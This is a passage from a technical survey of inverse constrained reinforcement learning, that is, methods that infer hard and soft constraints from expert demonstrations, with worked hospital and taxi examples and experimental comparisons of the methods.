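$$P_C(\tau)=\frac{P(\tau)}{1-p_C}$$

The joint likelihood of $N$ demonstrations rises by a factor of $(1-p_C)^{-N}$ if none of them breaks the constraint, and falls to zero if any does.

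For example, suppose the nominal model predicts that 40% of a taxi driver's trips will cross a certain bridge, but none of ten recorded trips does. Assuming the bridge is closed multiplies the likelihood of the ten trips by $(1/0.6)^{10}\approx165$. Assuming instead that a side street is closed, when only 5% of trips were predicted to use it, multiplies the likelihood by about 1.7. Scobee and Sastry treat all candidate constraints as equally plausible beforehand, so the best candidate is the one that removes the most predicted probability without ruling out a demonstration.

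Their algorithm finds it by calculating the share of predicted trajectories that enter each state, use each action or show each feature at least once. Repeats within a trajectory don't count, because a single occurrence is enough to break a hard constraint.

The range of candidate constraints has to be limited. If the learner could forbid any combination of states and actions, the most likely answer would always be to forbid everything the expert was not seen doing. Scobee and Sastry therefore consider only constraints on a single state, action or feature. They add the best candidate, recompute the predictions and repeat. This greedy procedure can miss the best combination, but they prove that after two rounds it has removed at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair. The guarantee declines towards 63% as the number of rounds grows.

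The learner also needs a stopping rule. A rule based on likelihood would depend on the number of demonstrations. With 100 trips instead of ten, even the side street would raise the likelihood by a factor of about 169. Scobee and Sastry instead use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predicted distribution of trajectories is from the observed one. They stop when the best remaining candidate would reduce this divergence by no more than a threshold, which they set at 0.1.

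Because every permitted trajectory gains probability by the same factor, the reduction is $-\ln(1-p_C)$. The threshold of 0.1 therefore means that a constraint is accepted only if it removes more than 9.5% of the remaining probability. The bridge's reduction of 0.51 is above the threshold, and the side street's reduction of 0.05 is below it.

### What the greedy method finds and misses

Scobee and Sastry first tested the method on a simulated nine-by-nine grid, where an agent tries to take the shortest route between two corners. From 100 demonstrations, the method recovered constraints on features, actions and states, but it missed others. One was a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so even an unconstrained agent would almost never have made that move, and its absence from the demonstrations was little evidence of a ban.

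Any method that learns from what experts avoid can find evidence of a constraint only where breaking it would have been worthwhile. A learner who can choose the expert's tasks can get more evidence by setting a start and a goal whose best route runs through a suspected obstacle. If the expert takes that route, the suspicion is wrong, while repeated detours support it. Active constraint learning uses this idea, choosing demonstrations for what they would reveal.

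The second test used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into cells one foot square and considered only constraints on cells. They also recorded people walking through the same space without the obstacle, and learned a reward based on distance from those recordings using standard maximum-entropy IRL.

The method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the floor. It did not mark every cell the obstacle covered, but the cells it marked made visits to the rest unlikely. It also marked three cells where there was no obstacle. A lower threshold would have marked more of the real obstacle, but might also have marked more cells wrongly.

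Chance alone could produce errors like these. If the model expects 9.5% of walkers to cross a free cell, which is right at the threshold, the probability that 16 independent walks all miss it is about 20%, and a floor contains many cells. With 100 walks, the probability would be below 0.01%. The simulated grid also had fewer false constraints as the number of demonstrations grew. The errors could also come from the reward. If people like to leave some space around an obstacle, a reward based only on distance will make the cells beside it look forbidden.

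The method's maximum-entropy formula for trajectory probabilities is also exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes, and a single demonstration that carelessly violates a real constraint is enough to rule that constraint out. Scobee and Sastry name both limitations as subjects for further work.

### Neural networks in place of lists

Checking candidates one by one is impossible when states and actions vary continuously, as they do for a robot with many joints. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of forbidden cells with a neural network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$ that outputs a number between 0 (the action is forbidden in that state) and 1 (it is allowed). Multiplying these numbers along a trajectory gives the trajectory's score.

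Training alternates between two steps. In the first, a reinforcement-learning algorithm finds a policy that earns as much of the known reward as possible while nearly always staying within what the network allows. In the second, the network's parameters $\theta$ move in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

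This raises the scores of what the expert does and lowers the scores of what the current policy does. Where the two behave alike, the terms cancel. If the policy takes a profitable shortcut that the expert never takes, its score falls until the policy stops taking it. An extra term pulls all scores towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

The learner needs no recorded violations for this, because its own policy generates the examples of forbidden behaviour. It does need a simulator in which that policy can violate constraints safely. Anwar and colleagues suggest learning from logged data alone as an extension, since even a basic simulator is hard to build for some systems, such as industrial plants.

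Their main experiments used two simulated robots, HalfCheetah, which has 18 state variables and 6 action variables, and the four-legged Ant, which has 113 and 8. Both earn reward for covering distance and can move backwards more easily than forwards, so the researchers prohibited positions more than 3 units behind the origin. Only the experts were given this constraint. The learner's policies matched the experts' reward. A rival method that adds $\log\zeta$ to the reward as a penalty also matched it, while a simple classifier trained to tell expert behaviour from unconstrained behaviour did much worse.

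### Limits that hold on average

Neither of these methods could recover the hospital's cap, because they look for actions the expert never takes, and the doctors prescribe both treatments. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) addresses soft constraints like this cap.

Their method also alternates between improving a policy and adjusting the constraint. It keeps the set $\Pi$ of all policies found so far and looks for the cost function $c$ that solves

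$$\max_c\ \min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ J_\pi(c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\pi_E}(c)\le\beta$$

where $J_\pi(c)$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$, $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $\beta$ is the limit. The aim is to make every earlier policy too expensive while keeping the expert within the limit. Gaurav and colleagues fix $\beta$ in advance, which loses nothing, because a cost of 1 with a limit of 0.75 is the same constraint as a cost of 4 with a limit of 3.

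The idea works in one round on the treatment data. Each treatment has a cost between 0 and 1, the limit on average cost is 0.75, and the known reward gap is 2. The first policy gives B to 88% of patients. Assigning a cost of 1 to B and 0 to A raises that policy's average cost to 0.88, the highest possible while the doctors' average cost stays within the limit, at 0.75. The next policy must also stay within the limit, so it gives B to 75% of patients, as the doctors do.

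Gaurav and colleagues prove that this alternation converges to the expert's behaviour if only one policy is optimal. Their practical algorithm replaces the minimum over earlier policies with a weighted average, which is easier to compute but no longer guarantees convergence. They compared this algorithm with Anwar and colleagues' method and the penalty method on two seven-by-seven grids and two versions of CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole. The table gives the mean squared error between the learned and true constraints, averaged over five runs.

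| Method | Grid A | Grid B | CartPole, move right | CartPole, stay in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty added to the reward | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Anwar and colleagues | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Gaurav and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The new method had the lowest error on all four tasks. It also came closest to the expert's behaviour on each, although it barely beat the penalty method on Grid B. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Anwar and colleagues' method, because Gaurav and colleagues kept its original settings except for those the methods shared. They acknowledge that it may need more careful tuning for each constraint.

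They also applied all three methods to recordings of highway traffic, to learn which combinations of speed and distance to the car in front are acceptable. Both rival methods marked more of the drivers' behaviour as unacceptable than the third did. That counts against them, but nobody can calculate the methods' errors because the drivers' true constraint is unknown.

Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, start from the mathematical conditions that the solution of a constrained problem must satisfy. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. For doctors with a reward gap of 2, a share $p$ of patients on B and an unknown cap $b$, they are

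$$2-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\xi=0,\qquad \xi\,(p-b)=0,\qquad p\le b,\qquad \xi\ge0$$

At the observed share of 0.75, the first condition gives the multiplier found earlier, $\xi=0.90$. Since that is not zero, the second condition requires $p=b$, so the cap is 75%.

Real demonstrations are noisy and rarely satisfy such conditions exactly. Papadimitriou and Li therefore look for the constraint that minimises the KKT residual, a measure of how badly the conditions fail, and adjust some of the unknowns while holding the others fixed. If the residual is the sum of squared errors in the two equations, it is 0 for a cap of 75% and at least 0.018 for a cap of 90%. Checking optimality conditions is attractive because the learner can do it at the expert's recorded behaviour, without solving a new reinforcement-learning problem for every candidate constraint. However, in complicated problems, behaviour can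 satisfy the conditions without being the best overall.

### A common benchmark, and a posterior over constraints

Early studies each used their own tasks and demonstrations, which made their results hard to compare. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a shared set of tests that includes grids, five simulated robots with limits on their position, and driving environments based on recorded highway traffic, with limits on speed and on the distance between cars.

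Even in the driving environments, the demonstrations come from artificial experts. To be able to check a learner's answer, Liu, Luo and colleagues chose the constraints themselves, trained agents to respect them, and recorded only trajectories without violations. They also provide demonstration sets that include violations. The experts are not guaranteed to be optimal, and in some of the easier environments the learners outperformed the algorithm that trained the experts.

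The benchmark has two measures. The violation rate is the probability that the learner's policy breaks the true constraint during a trajectory, and the feasible reward is what the policy earns before its first violation. A robot that never moves would have a perfect violation rate but a poor feasible reward. Neither measure compares the learned constraint with the true one directly, so a learner can do well on both even if it wrongly forbids large areas that the task never requires entering.

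Liu, Luo and colleagues also propose a method that learns a range of plausible constraints instead of a single one. For each state and action, a neural network outputs the two parameters of a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each level of permission between 0 and 1 is. For example, Beta(2, 2) and Beta(20, 20) both have a mean of 0.5, but their standard deviations are 0.22 and 0.08. A method that outputs only 0.5 can't distinguish a poorly supported guess from a well-supported intermediate value.

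This posterior (the distribution given the demonstrations) is too hard to calculate exactly in large problems. The method therefore maximises a balance of two terms, which measure how well the constraints explain the demonstrations and how close their distribution stays to an initial one. The second term discourages unnecessary constraints, but it depends on the researcher's choice of initial distribution. This choice matters most where the demonstrations provide little information.

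### Can a penalty do the work of a constraint?

If a constrained expert behaves like an unconstrained one with a modified reward, the learner might not need special methods. It could use standard IRL to learn a penalty and subtract it from the known reward. Researchers disagree about whether this approach loses anything.

The main argument for inferring constraints, rather than adding penalties to the reward, is that constraints transfer better to new tasks. Suppose a taxi driver always takes the quickest permitted route and never uses a closed road through a park, although it would save 3 minutes. Any penalty above 3 minutes is consistent with this behaviour, so suppose the learner assigns a penalty of 4. On a new trip, the park road would save 10 minutes. A taxi that follows the penalised reward will now drive through the park, while one that treats the road as forbidden will still avoid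 it.

Anwar and colleagues tested transfer by applying constraints learned from the Ant robot to two others, an Ant with two disabled legs and a simple Point robot that earns reward for moving in a circle. Only their own method allowed the new robots to match expert performance. With the penalty method, the robots never broke the constraint but earned less than robots that ignored it, even though the latter's runs ended when they broke it. The penalty method had matched the expert on the original task, so its faults appeared only on transfer.

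That result is weaker evidence for constraints than it appears. The learned penalties failed because they covered too much and discouraged the robots from harmless behaviour, not because they were too small, as in the taxi example. The simple classifier failed in the same way, even though Anwar and colleagues applied its output as a constraint rather than a penalty. The experiment therefore shows that some learning methods produce overly broad prohibitions, but it doesn't isolate the effect of using a penalty.

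Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the case for standard IRL. They start from a formulation of ICRL with three nested parts:

$$\sup_{c}\ \max_{\lambda>0}\ \min_{\pi}\ J(\pi_E,\,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,\,r-\lambda c)$$

Here $J(\pi,r)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, and $\lambda$ is the multiplier on the cost $c$, not the temperature. The aim is to find a penalised reward under which the expert outperforms every alternative by as much as possible. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also describe this three-level structure as inherently complex because its parts depend on one another.

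Hugessen and colleagues observe that the multiplier, one of the three parts, is often redundant. A cost of 2 with a multiplier of 1 has the same effect as a cost of 1 with a multiplier of 2. If the learner can scale its cost function freely, it can absorb the multiplier into the cost, which leaves standard IRL with part of the reward already known. The argument fails if the costs are bounded, as with a network whose output always lies between 0 and 1.

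They tested the simplified method on the benchmark's five robots, training it five times on each. Even a basic version had a lower violation rate than a maximum-entropy ICRL method based on Anwar and colleagues' work, and the difference was statistically significant on three of four summary statistics. A version with several additions for stability also earned significantly more feasible reward on all four. The most useful addition replaced hard bounds on the penalty with a term that pushes the penalty on the expert's behaviour towards zero.

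Earlier penalty methods did poorly when demonstrations violated the constraint. Hugessen and colleagues used HalfCheetah data in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories broke the constraint. An earlier penalty method earned no feasible reward at any of these levels. Their own method earned more on average than the ICRL method, though the difference was significant only at 20%, and both had violation rates near zero.

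These results show that standard IRL can compete with ICRL, but not that it is generally better. Results varied a lot between runs, and on two of the five robots the two approaches were statistically indistinguishable on both measures. The methods also used different reinforcement-learning algorithms. Hugessen and colleagues tried to rebuild the ICRL method with their own algorithm, but their version performed poorly, so they could not separate the effect of the approach from the effect of the algorithm.

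They argue that learning a penalty does not hurt transfer, because the penalty is the same function that ICRL would have learned, up to scale. It can therefore be learned as a penalty and reused as a constraint with a new multiplier. In the treatment data, for example, with a known gap of 2, the learner finds a penalty of 0.90 on B. The doctors' average cost under that penalty is $0.90\times0.75=0.675$, and using this as the limit recovers the 75% cap. In the earlier aftercare example, where a fixed penalty let the share of B rise to 89%, the multiplier on this cap would rise from 0.90 to 1.90 and hold the share at 75%.

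Much of the disagreement therefore disappears when learning a constraint is treated separately from using it. A penalty is an adequate way to learn a constraint if the learner can scale it freely, but keeping the penalty at its original size is unsafe when the task changes. For a soft limit, the learner must also save the expert's average cost, because the penalty alone doesn't contain the limit.

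### Forbidden states and doomed ones

Even when the penalty is turned back into a constraint, it may still not suit a different machine. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that the learned constraint can depend on what the expert was physically able to do.

Suppose a car is heading for a tree at 20 metres per second on a road too narrow to swerve. Its brakes can slow it by at most 4 metres per second every second, so it needs 50 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from the tree, it can no longer avoid a crash. The failure set contains only the states in which the car has hit the tree, while the backward reachable tube also contains every state from which a crash is inevitable. In a system with disturbances such as wind, the tube includes states from which the worst possible disturbance would cause a failure whatever the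 driver did.

A safe expert never enters either set. Qadri and colleagues prove that an expert who must avoid the tree has exactly the same optimal policies as one who must avoid the whole tube. A learner therefore can't determine from safe demonstrations which of the two constraints the expert was following.

Their main theorem shows that a common type of learner will choose the tube. This learner trains a classifier to separate the states that an unconstrained policy visits from the states the expert visits, and the ideal classifier assigns each state the score

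$$\hat c(s)=\ln\frac{\rho_{\text{free}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

where $\rho$ is how often each policy visits the state. An unconstrained maximum-entropy policy visits every state at least occasionally. The constrained expert visits every state outside the tube and none inside it. The score is therefore infinite throughout the tube and finite elsewhere, so the learner forbids the entire tube.

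The proof assumes a perfect classifier and an expert who covers all the safe states. To see what happens without those assumptions, Qadri and colleagues simulated a small car that had to avoid a circular obstacle, and learned constraints from about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. One version of the car could change its speed and direction quickly, and the other had less than half as much control. The learned constraints resembled the true tubes, which the researchers computed numerically. The agile car's constraint was close to the obstacle itself, and the less agile car's was larger. The remaining errors came from areas that few demonstrations covered.

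Earlier studies often used agile robots, for which the tube and the failure set are nearly the same, so they were unlikely to reveal the difference. The difference matters when a constraint learned from one machine is applied to a more capable one. A car that can slow by 8 metres per second every second needs only 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. A constraint learned from the car with weaker brakes would still keep this car 50 metres away at that speed.

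Moving a constraint to a less capable machine is easier. The assumptions Qadri and colleagues make suggest that the learned constraint takes away no safe options in this case. They take the less capable machine's tube to contain the more capable one's, so any route that keeps the less capable machine safe stays outside both. This conflicts with their claim that the result is overcautious in this direction too, unless the original machine was agile enough to avoid the obstacle from anywhere. The less capable machine must still compute for itself how early to brake.

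Qadri and colleagues propose learning separate constraints from experts with different dynamics and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid, which would approximate the failure set. Scobee and Sastry's method handles part of the problem by listing forbidden states and then automatically forbidding any action that is certain to lead to them, working backwards until nothing more changes. The learner can then store the obstacle separately and recompute the approach to it for each new machine. But the obstacle and the tube rule out the same trajectories, so the learner can't choose between them from the demonstrations alone and has to prefer the obstacle because it is the smaller set.

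### When the assumed reward is wrong

All of these methods attribute any difference between the predicted and observed behaviour to a constraint. If a wrong assumed reward makes the prediction inaccurate, the learner will infer a constraint that doesn't exist or miss one that does. Gaurav and colleagues assume a known reward because it is hard to tell whether an expert is obeying a constraint, pursuing a reward, or both.

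The treatment data show how much depends on the assumption. Each row of the table uses the same 25/75 split.

| Assumed gap in favour of B | Limit the learner infers | Multiplier | Predicted share of B if the limit is lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A capped at 25% | 0.60 | 62% |
| 1.10 | No active limit | 0 | 75% |
| 2 | B capped at 75% | 0.90 | 88% |
| 3 | B capped at 75% | 1.90 | 95% |

If the true gap is 1.10 and the hospital has plenty of both treatments, a learner who assumes a gap of 2 will wrongly report a shortage of B, and one who assumes 0.5 will wrongly report a shortage of A. All four explanations fit perfectly, so the learner can't detect the error from the quality of the fit.

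If the cap on B is real and the true gap is 2, assuming 3 does less damage. The learner still finds the right cap, since the doctors' behaviour stops exactly there, but it overstates the multiplier by 1. In general, a learned penalty $\hat c$ contains the whole error in the assumed reward $\hat r$:

$$\hat c=c^*+(\hat r-r^*)$$

where $c^*$ is the true penalty and $r^*$ the true reward, and the equation holds up to potential shaping. Many methods allow only positive penalties. If the assumed reward is too low for some action, they can't correct it with a bonus, so they penalise the alternatives instead. That is how the learner in the first row comes to infer a limit on A.

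A wrong temperature has the same effect as a wrong reward. Suppose the true gap is 2, but the doctors' choices are more random than the learner assumes, with a temperature of 1.82 instead of 1. Doctors with no limit would then give B to 75% of patients, and the learner would infer a cap even though it has the right reward.

A learner that infers hard constraints can mistake a mild dislike for a prohibition. Suppose the taxi driver finds the bridge unpleasant and uses it on only 5% of trips, but the learner's reward counts only minutes, so the learner expects the bridge on 40% of trips. There is about a 60% chance that the driver will avoid the bridge on ten trips in a row. If that happens, the learner will calculate that the data are 165 times more likely if the bridge is closed, and conclude that it is closed. The learner can also miss a real constraint. If the bridge is closed but the learner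 underestimates how much time it saves and expects it on only 5% of trips, the candidate constraint falls below Scobee and Sastry's threshold.

Experts who make mistakes cause a similar problem. Gaurav and colleagues expect that, if the demonstrations are not optimal, their method would find some other constraint under which they are. For example, a driver who takes a long route out of habit would seem to be avoiding a closed road.

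The best protection is evidence about the reward from a situation where the suspected constraint was absent. Scobee and Sastry got this evidence by learning the walkers' reward before putting the obstacle on the floor. The hospital's older records may contain similar evidence. If doctors gave B to 88% of patients before the suspected shortage, the fall to 75% suggests a new limit. If they already gave it to 75%, the learner has no reason to infer one. The comparison assumes that the doctors' preferences and the mix of patients stayed the same.

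## When both the reward and the constraints are unknown

A learner who knows neither how strongly the doctors prefer treatment B nor whether the hospital limits it can explain the 25/75 data in three ways. The reward gap may be 1.10 in favour of B, with no active limit. The hospital may cap B at 75%, in which case any larger gap also fits the data. Or it may cap A at 25%, in which case any smaller gap fits, including negative ones.

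All three explanations give each patient a 75% chance of receiving B, so any sequence of choices is equally probable under all three. Data on a million more patients would narrow the estimate of B's share to within a tenth of a percentage point without favouring any of the explanations. Liu and colleagues note that inferring either a reward or a constraint is already ambiguous, and that inferring both at once can make the ambiguity much worse.

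A physical shortage might show up in how use varies between batches, even if it doesn't show in the totals. If the pharmacy gets 75 doses of B for every 100 patients, no batch of 100 will use more than 75, whereas doctors choosing freely would exceed 75 in nearly half of all batches. But the soft constraints in a CMDP limit only an expected cost, so they leave no such pattern. The learner then needs data from experts in different circumstances, or stronger assumptions about what they want.

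### The same constraint under different tasks

Suppose the hospital treats three groups of patients, and the advantage of B differs between them. If doctors give B to 60% of one group and to exactly 75% of each of the others, a cap of 75% is a natural explanation. Without a cap, two different groups would have to have the same reward gap by coincidence. But if there is a cap, the doctors' choices don't show how large the gaps in those two groups are.

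Most multi-task methods avoid this remaining problem by assuming that the learner knows the reward for each task. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) assume that the learner also knows the dynamics. They reason that any trajectory with a higher reward than the demonstrated one must be unsafe, or the expert would have taken it. Their method samples such trajectories and looks for forbidden regions that rule out all of them but none of the demonstrations. It learns a guaranteed subset of the true constraint.

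Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, object that this sampling is difficult in high-dimensional problems. Their own method needs only a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that can interact with the environment. It extends single-task constraint learning to $K$ tasks with known rewards $r^i$ and one unknown cost $c$:

$$\max_{c}\ \min_{\pi^{1},\dots,\pi^{K}}\ \max_{\lambda^{1},\dots,\lambda^{K}>0}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[\lambda^i\,\Delta_i(c)-\Delta_i(r^i)\Big]$$

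Here $\Delta_i(c)$ is how much more cost the learner's policy for task $i$ incurs than the expert's, and $\Delta_i(r^i)$ is how much more reward it earns.

In each round, the method finds the best policy for every task under the current constraint. It then pools the data from all the tasks and chooses the constraint that best separates these policies from the experts. With a single task, the learner can easily forbid everything the expert had no reason to do. Pooling makes this less likely, because an expert with a different task may have done some of those things.

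Each task has its own multiplier $\lambda^i$, so no single penalty has to work for every task. For example, holding the share of B at 75% takes a penalty of 0.90 in a group with a reward gap of 2, but 1.90 in a group with a gap of 3. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that a single penalty that works for every task may not exist, even when the learner knows the rewards.

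Kim and colleagues also ask when the demonstrations determine the constraint completely. Their condition requires as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, all exactly at the limit, with none a mixture of the others. A road network with 1,000 junctions and four turns at each would need 4,000 such experts. The condition can't be met in the treatment example, where it requires two different experts at the cap but all experts at the cap behave identically, even though one expert is enough to reveal the cap.

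They regard full recovery as too ambitious and offer a weaker guarantee. Given enough randomly sampled tasks, the learned policies will be nearly as safe and successful as the experts, on average over new tasks. Halving the error in estimating each constraint's average performance takes four times as many tasks.

In the main experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach ten different goals in a maze. It could walk through the walls but received a penalty for every step inside one. The experts knew about this penalty, but the learner did not. With data from all ten tasks, the learner matched the experts' reward and safety after one round and later recovered most of the maze. A learner with data from only one task inferred extra walls that would have blocked more than half of the goals. Learning ten constraints separately and then averaging them, or taking the strictest, also failed,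 so the benefit came from fitting one constraint to all the data.

### Experts with the same reward in different environments

If the experts share a reward but face different conditions, the learner can compare their behaviour to work out the reward itself. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the learner knows each expert's dynamics and discount factor, and that every expert is unconstrained and follows the maximum-entropy model.

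For example, suppose two doctors have the same reward, but one discounts the next period by a factor of 0.9 and the other by 0.5. The first gives B to 75% of patients and the second to 87%. Let $x$ be the immediate advantage of B, and $D$ the advantage of A one period later. The two shares give

$$x-0.9D=1.10,\qquad x-0.5D=1.90$$

so $D=2$ and $x=2.90$. Neither doctor's choices would have revealed this alone.

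Rolland and colleagues do the same for any number of states. Cao and colleagues' formula expresses the reward in terms of an expert's policy and unknown value function. Since both experts have the same reward, the learner can set the two expressions equal:

$$\lambda\log\pi_1(a\mid s)-\gamma_1\mathbb{E}_1[v_1(s')]+v_1(s)=\lambda\log\pi_2(a\mid s)-\gamma_2\mathbb{E}_2[v_2(s')]+v_2(s)$$

This gives one linear equation for each state and action, with $2n$ unknowns for $n$ states. The equations determine the reward up to a constant exactly when their matrix has rank $2n-1$. Cao and colleagues gave an equivalent condition, but this version is much easier to check.

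Some rewards cannot be fully recovered, however many experts the learner observes. Suppose the state includes the weather, which changes independently of everything else. A taxi driver may enjoy sunny days, but the choice of route doesn't affect the weather, so the driver's behaviour can't reveal that preference. Rolland and colleagues prove that any such variable prevents the learner from fully recovering the reward. Not knowing that part of the reward does no harm as long as the actions still have no effect on the variable.

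An unnoticed constraint causes a larger error. Suppose the second doctor's hospital caps B at 75%. Both doctors now give B to 75% of patients, and the learner concludes that $D=0$ and $x=1.10$. A third doctor with a discount factor of 0.7 would give B to 82%, exposing the mistake, unless the same cap applied. Different environments therefore help to separate immediate reward from future value, but they separate reward from constraint only if the limits also differ or are inactive for some experts.

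### Prior beliefs about goals and constraints

With only one expert and one environment, the learner can still rank some explanations above others before seeing the data. A Bayesian learner does this with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible combination of reward and constraint.

Park, Noseworthy and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a prior suited to robot tasks with several stages. For example, a robot carrying a full cup must keep it upright until it has put the cup down. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, the method divides a demonstration into segments, each with its own goal and constraint. The reward is positive in the goal state and zero elsewhere, and the constraint marks each state as safe or unsafe. The learner then searches for the most probable combination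 of segments, goals and constraints, given the prior and the demonstration. "Nonparametric" means that the number of segments doesn't have to be fixed in advance.

If only the goal has value, a detour can't reflect a preference for particular places along the way, so a constraint becomes the likely explanation. This assumption would be a poor one for a taxi driver who likes scenic routes. Park and colleagues applied the method to two tasks in which a robot arm used tools, and it also worked in situations that were not in the demonstrations.

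In the treatment example, the prior can determine whether the data raise or lower the probability of a cap. Suppose the learner starts with a 10% belief that the hospital caps B somewhere between 50% and 100%, and considers all gaps from 0 to 5 equally likely. An unlimited amount of data with the 25/75 split raises the probability of a cap to about 18%. If the learner instead considers only gaps from 0 to 2, the same data lower it to about 9%.

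### Safe behaviour without knowing the rewards

To act safely, a learner may not need to separate the reward from the constraint. Lindner and colleagues propose Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), which needs only safe demonstrations that share the same constraints and a list of the features that determine the costs. The experts can have different, unknown rewards, and the safety guarantee holds even if they are bad at their tasks.

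The guarantee comes from the fact that expected costs average out. If two policies each keep a cost within its limit $b$, so does a mixture that follows $\pi_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $\pi_2$ otherwise:

$$\alpha J_{\pi_1}(c)+(1-\alpha)J_{\pi_2}(c)\le b$$

Choosing at random among the demonstrated policies is safe for every cost and limit that the demonstrations respect, so the learner doesn't have to know those costs or limits. However, it must choose a whole policy each time rather than blend individual movements. If one taxi passes a roadblock on the left and another passes it on the right, choosing one of their routes at random is safe, but averaging their steering could drive the taxi into the roadblock.

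The learner treats all mixtures of the experts' behaviours as its safe set. If three hospitals with the same unknown cap give B to 40%, 60% and 75% of patients, every share from 40% to 75% must be safe. For a new group of patients, the learner picks the best share within that range.

The learner will be too cautious if the experts stopped short of the limit. If no hospital has a cap and the doctors just preferred those shares, the best share for patients with a reward gap of 2 would be 88%, but the learner would stop at 75%. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe, since the true limit could lie at the edge of what the experts did. With only the original 25/75 data, the safe set contains a single share, 75%.

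Kim and colleagues criticise the method for replaying old behaviour, which could be very poor for a new task. This criticism is accurate when the features record every state-action pair and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The best point in the safe set is then always a corner, and every corner is a demonstration. The method can choose from a wider range of behaviour when the constraints depend on only a few features, such as speed and distance to other cars, because a new route can have the same average feature values as the old ones.

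The loss disappears as the learner sees more experts with sufficiently varied rewards, but this can take many demonstrations. For perfectly optimal experts and a safe set with 10 corners, the paper's bound requires about 1,060 demonstrations for a 95% chance of losing nothing on a new task. With 100 corners, it requires about 15,200.

Unsafe or noisy data can also make the set too large. If one hospital broke the cap and gave B to 85% of patients, 85% would look safe. Sampling error has a similar effect even when every hospital obeys the cap. If ten hospitals are all at the 75% cap and each supplies data on 100 patients, the highest observed share will typically be about 82%. Lindner and colleagues suggest allowing for this uncertainty when building the set, which makes it even more conservative.

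On grids of 100 cells, with limits on how often the agent could enter ten of them, CoCoRL consistently found safe policies, including for new goals and new dynamics. Three methods based on standard IRL broke the limits, even one that was given the experts' rewards. In a driving simulation, the learner saw cars turn left or right at an intersection and then had to drive straight on. CoCoRL again stayed safe, and it earned high rewards with about 200 demonstrations. Sometimes the search found no policy within the safe set, and the car then waited before the intersection.

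### Experts with different preferences

Many data sets don't record which task or preference lay behind each demonstration. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to recover the experts' differing preferences and their shared constraints from such data. Their motivating example is urban traffic, where some drivers want the shortest route and others a scenic one, but all face the same rules and physical barriers.

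The method, called MOCI, assumes that there are $K$ types of expert and that the learner knows $K$ but not who belongs to which type. Type $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the demonstrations and has its own weights $w_k$ on a common set of features. All types follow the maximum-entropy model and must avoid the same set of forbidden states $C$. The learner also knows the dynamics. The probability of a trajectory that avoids $C$ is

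$$P(\tau)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,\frac{\exp(w_k^\top f(\tau))}{Z(C,w_k)}$$

where $Z$ adds up the exponential terms for all permitted trajectories. Trajectories that enter $C$ have probability zero.

MOCI fits this model by expectation–maximisation, which alternates between calculating the probability that each trajectory came from each type and using those probabilities to improve the model. For example, if a route has a probability of 3% under one type and 1% under another, and both types are equally common, there is a 75% probability that it came from the first type.

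In the improvement step, MOCI updates the types' shares and then their reward weights, counting each trajectory in proportion to these probabilities. It then adds forbidden states using Scobee and Sastry's greedy search, scoring each unvisited state by how much forbidding it would raise the likelihood under all the types together.

Shah and colleagues tested MOCI on small simulated grids with grass, rocks, normal ground and forbidden water. They generated ten trajectories from an expert who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks, and shuffled them together. MOCI identified the water cells and correctly inferred each expert's favourite terrain, but it also marked as forbidden some harmless cells that neither expert had visited.

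On a five-by-five grid, the constraint MOCI inferred had a mean squared error of 0.027, equivalent to misjudging about two-thirds of a cell. The error was 0.25 for a later version of Scobee and Sastry's method and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' method. MOCI took 2.4 times as long as the later version of Scobee and Sastry's method, but ran about 13 times faster than Anwar and colleagues' method. Both of the other methods need a known reward and assume a single kind of expert, so the test data violated their assumptions.

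A further test in the paper's appendix casts doubt on whether the improvement came from recognising different types. Shah and colleagues ran MOCI on 50 sets of mixed demonstrations, once with one type and once with the correct two.

| Average over 50 runs | One type assumed | Two types assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of the constraint | 0.0267 | 0.0233 |
| Share of forbidden cells found | 93.5% | 95.5% |
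| Share of inferred constraints that were real | 85.7% | 86.9% |
| Share of free cells wrongly forbidden | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Log-likelihood per trajectory | −203.73 | −203.70 |

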